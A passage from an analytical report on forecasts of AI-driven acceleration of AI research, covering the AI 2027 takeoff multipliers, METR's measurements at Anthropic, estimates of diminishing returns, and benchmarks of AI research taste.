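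These figures let us roughly reconstruct what the formula implies. With p at −0.15, a maximum of 15 implies a weight of about two-thirds on compute. Thirty times as many coders would speed up experiments by a factor of about 1.7. If each coder also worked 30 times faster, and that speed counted in full, the factor would be about 3.7. That is somewhat below the AI 2027 forecast's multiplier of 5 for the SC, but well within the range of reasonable guesses.

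The AI 2027 forecast implies an exponent of 0.32 for copies, which already includes the shortage of experiment compute, whereas the new model applies its 0.5 before taking compute into account. The higher number therefore doesn't show that the forecasters became more optimistic about large teams. In the reconstruction, the exponent for coders falls to about 0.15 once compute is included. Even the 0.15 isn't directly comparable with the 0.32, because the forecast's extra workers do every kind of research and the formula's extra coders only code.

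The new model also addresses Amdahl's law. Within coding, a surplus of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold up the rest. But automation can reach 100%, and after that no coding task has to wait for a person. Kwa's simpler version applies Amdahl's law strictly, with automation approaching 100% but never reaching it. It still gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation and 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Much of this growth comes from compute, which the AI 2027 forecast holds fixed. Automating 99% of tasks multiplies labour by 100, but with the weights METR uses for labour, that alone would raise research output at most about fivefold.

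### Measurements from Anthropic and OpenAI

By late 2026 there was some evidence from real companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's main reasons.

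The doubling is not a progress multiplier of 2. The forecast's multiplier compares a company with and without AI and counts only software progress. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, when it already had some AI assistance, and counted all capability gains, including those from more training compute. AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration but not all of it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Compute did not speed up enough to explain the change, so software must have accelerated by more than the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of 2 to 3. This is the nearest equivalent to the forecast's multiplier, and about half the value the forecast gives the SC. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so labour has to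 increase by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, she raises this to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

Cotra means ten times the serial speed, not ten times the headcount, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. If the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.5 applied to all research labour, a company would need 100 times as many people for the same effect. Kwa (2026) used a different method to get a lower bound. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and he infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. His inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

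The doubling may have another explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to be responsible. Anthropic's acceleration, which came in late 2025, could be the same one-time gain arriving later. METR attributes most of the current speedup to AI, which counts against this explanation, but METR's reasons are redacted.

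OpenAI's data show an even sharper change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it receives any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

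This is even further from a progress multiplier, because loss depends on how much compute goes into pretraining, and there is no reason to think that loss falling seven times faster means seven times as much research progress. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the sudden drop could come from fixing that problem and applying two years of accumulated human research at once. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. The omission can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

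The Anthropic figures are more useful for judging bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a speedup of about 2 from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, which hold that more labour would hardly help. But he had always thought it more plausible that compute would become a bottleneck somewhat later, and a speedup of 2 is far below 25. He also says many new algorithms may work only in larger models. If so, software progress could slow sharply once training compute stopped growing, which the AI 2027 forecast assumes will happen.

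## Why does research taste account for the largest multipliers?

In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, an ASI makes software progress 2,000 times faster. Greater speed and more copies, after the discount for lack of diversity, account for a factor of about 10. The remaining factor of 200 comes from AIs being better researchers than the company's present staff. Most of that, a factor of 80, comes from research taste better than the best human's.

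Taste can contribute this much because it makes each experiment worth more, whereas a company with unlimited coding labour still has to wait for its experiments. On AXRP, Lifland described taste as a multiplier on experiment compute, so that five times better taste yields five times as much research from the same chips. This is true by arithmetic if the better experiments need no more compute than the old ones, but how much better they can get is an open question.

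### The survey behind 250 and 2,000

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, higher than the 4 times Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed beforehand. For research taste alone, the median was 3.25 times.

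Companies already employ people of mixed ability, so the AI 2027 Takeoff Forecast assumes that raising everyone to the top level would bring only half the doublings in the full gain of 6.25. This gives the square root of 6.25, or 2.5, which is the ability factor in the SAR's multiplier of 25.

The SIAR is two more jumps of the same size above the best researcher. The Takeoff Forecast multiplies by 3.25 for each of these jumps instead of 6.25, because engineering skill would probably no longer be what holds research back. This gives 25 × 3.25², or about 264, which is rounded to 250. Using 6.25 would have given almost 1,000.

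The AI 2027 Takeoff Forecast estimates that getting from SIAR to ASI takes 1.25 jumps of the size between SAR and SIAR. Slightly less than one jump gives the AI the required lead over a whole field instead of one company, and about half a jump extends its skill to every other kind of mental work. At a factor of 10 per jump, the multiplier would rise about 18-fold. The forecast reduces this to 8-fold to account for expected diminishing returns, so the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000.

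All of this assumes that gains continue at the same rate beyond the human range, which nobody has observed. There is a little evidence within the range. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* discusses a 12-person survey in which each step up in ability near the top was worth about as much as a step across the whole upper half. This suggests that gains don't flatten among people, but the survey doesn't cover abilities above the human range.

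The forecast can tolerate a fairly large error in the survey. If the best researchers' taste were worth only twice the median's, the SIAR's multiplier would be 100 and the ASI's about 340. With the human-only times unchanged, getting from SAR to ASI would take about eleven and a half months instead of five and a half. But if taste beyond the best human's added nothing and the multiplier stayed at 25, getting from SAR to ASI would take more than four and a half years.

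### Headroom above the best researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland think that better experiment selection alone could eventually make progress at least 1,000 times faster than it would be with the best humans choosing the experiments. The forecast depends only on the factor of 80, but both numbers rest on the same arguments.

The AI 2027 Takeoff Forecast begins with the spread of human ability. The median researcher at a leading company is probably 3 to 10 times better than the median AI researcher worldwide, and the best is about three times better than that. Most people could not do AI research at all. The distribution appears to have a heavy tail, with a few people far ahead of the rest, and the authors see no sign that the leaders are approaching a ceiling.

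The AI 2027 Takeoff Forecast guesses at the ceiling on research taste using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. By analogy, the best achievable human researcher might be as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their ordinary peers. The forecast suggests that a search of a thousand or a million Earths would find someone with about ten times better taste than anyone alive, which corresponds roughly to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR).

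The forecast's own assumptions imply a smaller number than its authors guessed. It treats ability within the company as lognormal, so the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve. If the best researcher is one in a thousand and has 3.25 times the median researcher's taste, the best person in a pool a thousand times larger would be about 1.9 times as good as today's best. In a pool a million times larger, the best would be about 3 times as good. About one person in 10²⁰ would be ten times as good. The tail would have to be much heavier than lognormal for that guess to be right.

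Lindy's law is also a weak guide here, because it applies to how long things last when we come across them at a random moment, whereas a skill's ceiling depends on the task. The best human players of noughts and crosses already play perfectly, while chess engines play far better than any person. Research is surely more like chess, so there is very likely some room for improvement beyond the best human researchers, but the analogy doesn't show how much.

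The argument from the space of possible minds is stronger, because AIs do not have to resemble unusually gifted people. Their designers can change the size of the network, its architecture and how it learns, so the rarity of a tenfold better human is largely irrelevant to whether someone could build an AI that good. But this argument doesn't produce a numerical estimate either. The AI 2027 Takeoff Forecast compares its authors to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore. It also points out that AIs may make discoveries humans never would. Because the multiplier compares AIs with unaided humans, it would then become infinite and stop being a useful measure.

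Even if there is plenty of room for better taste, an AI would have to learn it from something. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objects to treating taste as a general ability. The commenter argues that taste is a feel for which experiments will be informative, learned from the results of past ones, and that it goes out of date as research moves into new areas. Textbooks and expert interviews could give an AI a head start, but it would then need a steady supply of new results. If so, a shortage of experiment compute would also slow the growth of taste, unless AIs learned to draw more from each result.

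### How fast do the returns diminish?

The parameter r is the number of times the value of AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Once AIs do all the research, r determines whether progress speeds up. If r is 1, doubling cumulative effort doubles the speed of research. The next doubling then takes twice as much work at twice the speed, so it takes the same amount of time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, so doublings get quicker if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

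Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated r by dividing the doublings in progress by the doublings in total effort between an AI equal to the median researcher and a SAR. They used the guess behind their human-only times, that this step raises total effort from 10 to 15 years, or 0.58 doublings. They took the gain in progress to be about fivefold, or 2.32 doublings, which gives an r of 4. Replacing the fivefold gain with 6.25, from their survey, would give an r of 4.5, and replacing it with 3.25, the figure for taste, would give 2.9.

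The 19 human-only years between SAR and SIAR come from applying the same 0.58 doublings twice, so they aren't independent evidence for an r of 4. If the step from median researcher to SAR took ten years instead of five, r would be 2.3 and the next gap would be 60 human-only years, which would take about eleven months at the forecast's multipliers instead of three and a half months. The forecast's 80% interval for the step from median researcher to SAR is 1 to 25 years, which corresponds to an r of about 17 down to 1.3.

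Tom Davidson, whose modelling of AI takeoff Kokotajlo and Lifland draw on, estimated r at 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. He mainly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old system. Kokotajlo and Lifland say he should give more weight to how much more compute old algorithms would need to match a new system, which could be a far larger number. They argue that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best engines. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for new capabilities, but they think the adjustment should be larger.

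Efficiency measurements do miss something, but the choice of 4 over 2 is still a judgement. If the old methods could never have matched the new system, the gain is infinite, and no particular value of r follows from it.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think a self-sustaining software explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. But research also needs experimental data, which they doubt effort can replace for long. If the two were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and machinery are in US manufacturing, the explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise this position as saying that r is near or below 1 once experiments and data are included. They agree that these inputs matter, but expect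 r to stay well above 1.

Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of how well effort can substitute for experiments in AI research. It also points out that earlier coding tools did not dramatically accelerate progress, but this argument has weakened since Anthropic's progress roughly doubled. The disagreement partly depends on how to classify taste. If a better researcher is just more labour, a shortage of experiments will cancel most of the benefit. But if better taste means learning more from each experiment, it is equivalent to having more experiments, and the manufacturing comparison is much weaker.

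A more recent estimate also comes out near 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of compute. An explosion requires fast enough progress on both, because neither can make up for the other. The paper estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), and an explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations.

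This is a problem for the reply to Davidson, because large gains in what AIs can do would not be enough for an explosion if efficiency improved too slowly. However, Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute and research taste better than any human's, and the forecast's largest multipliers depend on such taste.

### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model estimates the growth of taste directly instead of working back from a guess about human-only time. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median's taste, slightly more than in the AI 2027 survey. It bases its estimate of how fast AI taste will improve on how quickly AIs crossed the human range in other skills. This is better than no data, but taste could easily be slower to learn than those skills, because research gives less frequent and less reliable feedback.

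On AXRP, Lifland used two parameters to explain when better research taste alone makes progress accelerate. Beta is the number of tenfold increases in total research needed to make software ten times more efficient, which the team estimates from the history of AI progress. M is the number of tenfold increases in research effort that this efficiency gain then produces by improving taste. Progress accelerates from taste alone only if M is greater than beta.

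*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses 0.315 for beta and 0.248 for M in the median case. With these values, making software ten times more efficient takes about 2.1 times as much total research but makes research only about 1.8 times as fast. If compute and coding stay the same, each doubling of uplift takes 20% longer than the one before. M divided by beta, about 0.79 here, plays the same role as r.

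| Estimate | r or its equivalent | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 forecast | 4 | 0.59 |
| Davidson in 2022 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Davidson's later estimate | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency only | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| AI Futures Model, taste only | 0.79 | 1.21 |

The team's own figure for AI 2027 is 0.66, which it rounds to 0.7. This figure probably differs from 0.59 because the multiplier rises only tenfold between SAR and SIAR, which implies an r of about 2.8 and a ratio of 0.64.

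By either figure, the change from AI 2027 is large. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of it to slower improvement in taste and describes the earlier estimate of r as crude. But the median case is close to the threshold, since progress would accelerate if M were only about 27% higher. With Lifland's settings, taste alone produces acceleration in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the doublings shorten at least as quickly as in AI 2027. (The 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the AI 2027 median is a separate result.) Among simulations in which the SC arrives in 2027, the share with faster shortening than in AI 2027 rises to 35%. Growing compute and further progress in coding can produce a fast takeoff when taste alone would not.

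### Measurements of AI research taste

Lifland told AXRP that essentially nobody had publicly studied how quickly AIs improve at research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published in October 2026, directly measures one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them.

They tested AI models on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model described each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same for everyone, wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt set the standard. A model that reached the same score with half the compute counted as having twice the taste, which is close to the definition of taste in the AI Futures Model.

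The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the expert standard, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the leading models' scores had doubled every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings, the chance that taste alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

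This is the best available evidence on how fast taste improves, and it supports a faster takeoff than the December 2025 model did. But the result depends on how one measures improvement. Recent models reached good answers much sooner, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much compute they used, improved more slowly, doubling only every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration.

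The tasks also had fast, clear scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the measured taste of the two models they tested fell by about half or more, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 final submissions by AIs contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any human submission, so this may partly reflect the tasks. The models were worse than the strongest experts at judging whether a small improvement was real, and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

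One experiment suggests that AIs can improve their research taste somewhat by thinking more. Forcing Claude Opus 5.0 to keep working between experiments cost 53% more and raised its score by a factor of 1.38, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. If the effect is real, faster AIs could use the time they spend waiting for results to choose their next experiments more carefully.

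The calculation that gives 88% assumes that the parts of taste *TasteVal* does not measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve as quickly. Models have done less well on these in other tests. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose follow-up experiments, predict the results and rank the proposals. Other AIs then ran and judged the experiments. Of 415 proposals, 194 were sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' top choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the first proposal each model wrote.

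*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work that human research communities went on to do. The AIs fell well short of matching that work, and had more trouble identifying the concrete approaches than the general directions. The study tests agreement with human researchers, so an AI with much better taste than theirs could also score badly. There is little sign of such an AI so far. Kanke cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set its research agenda.
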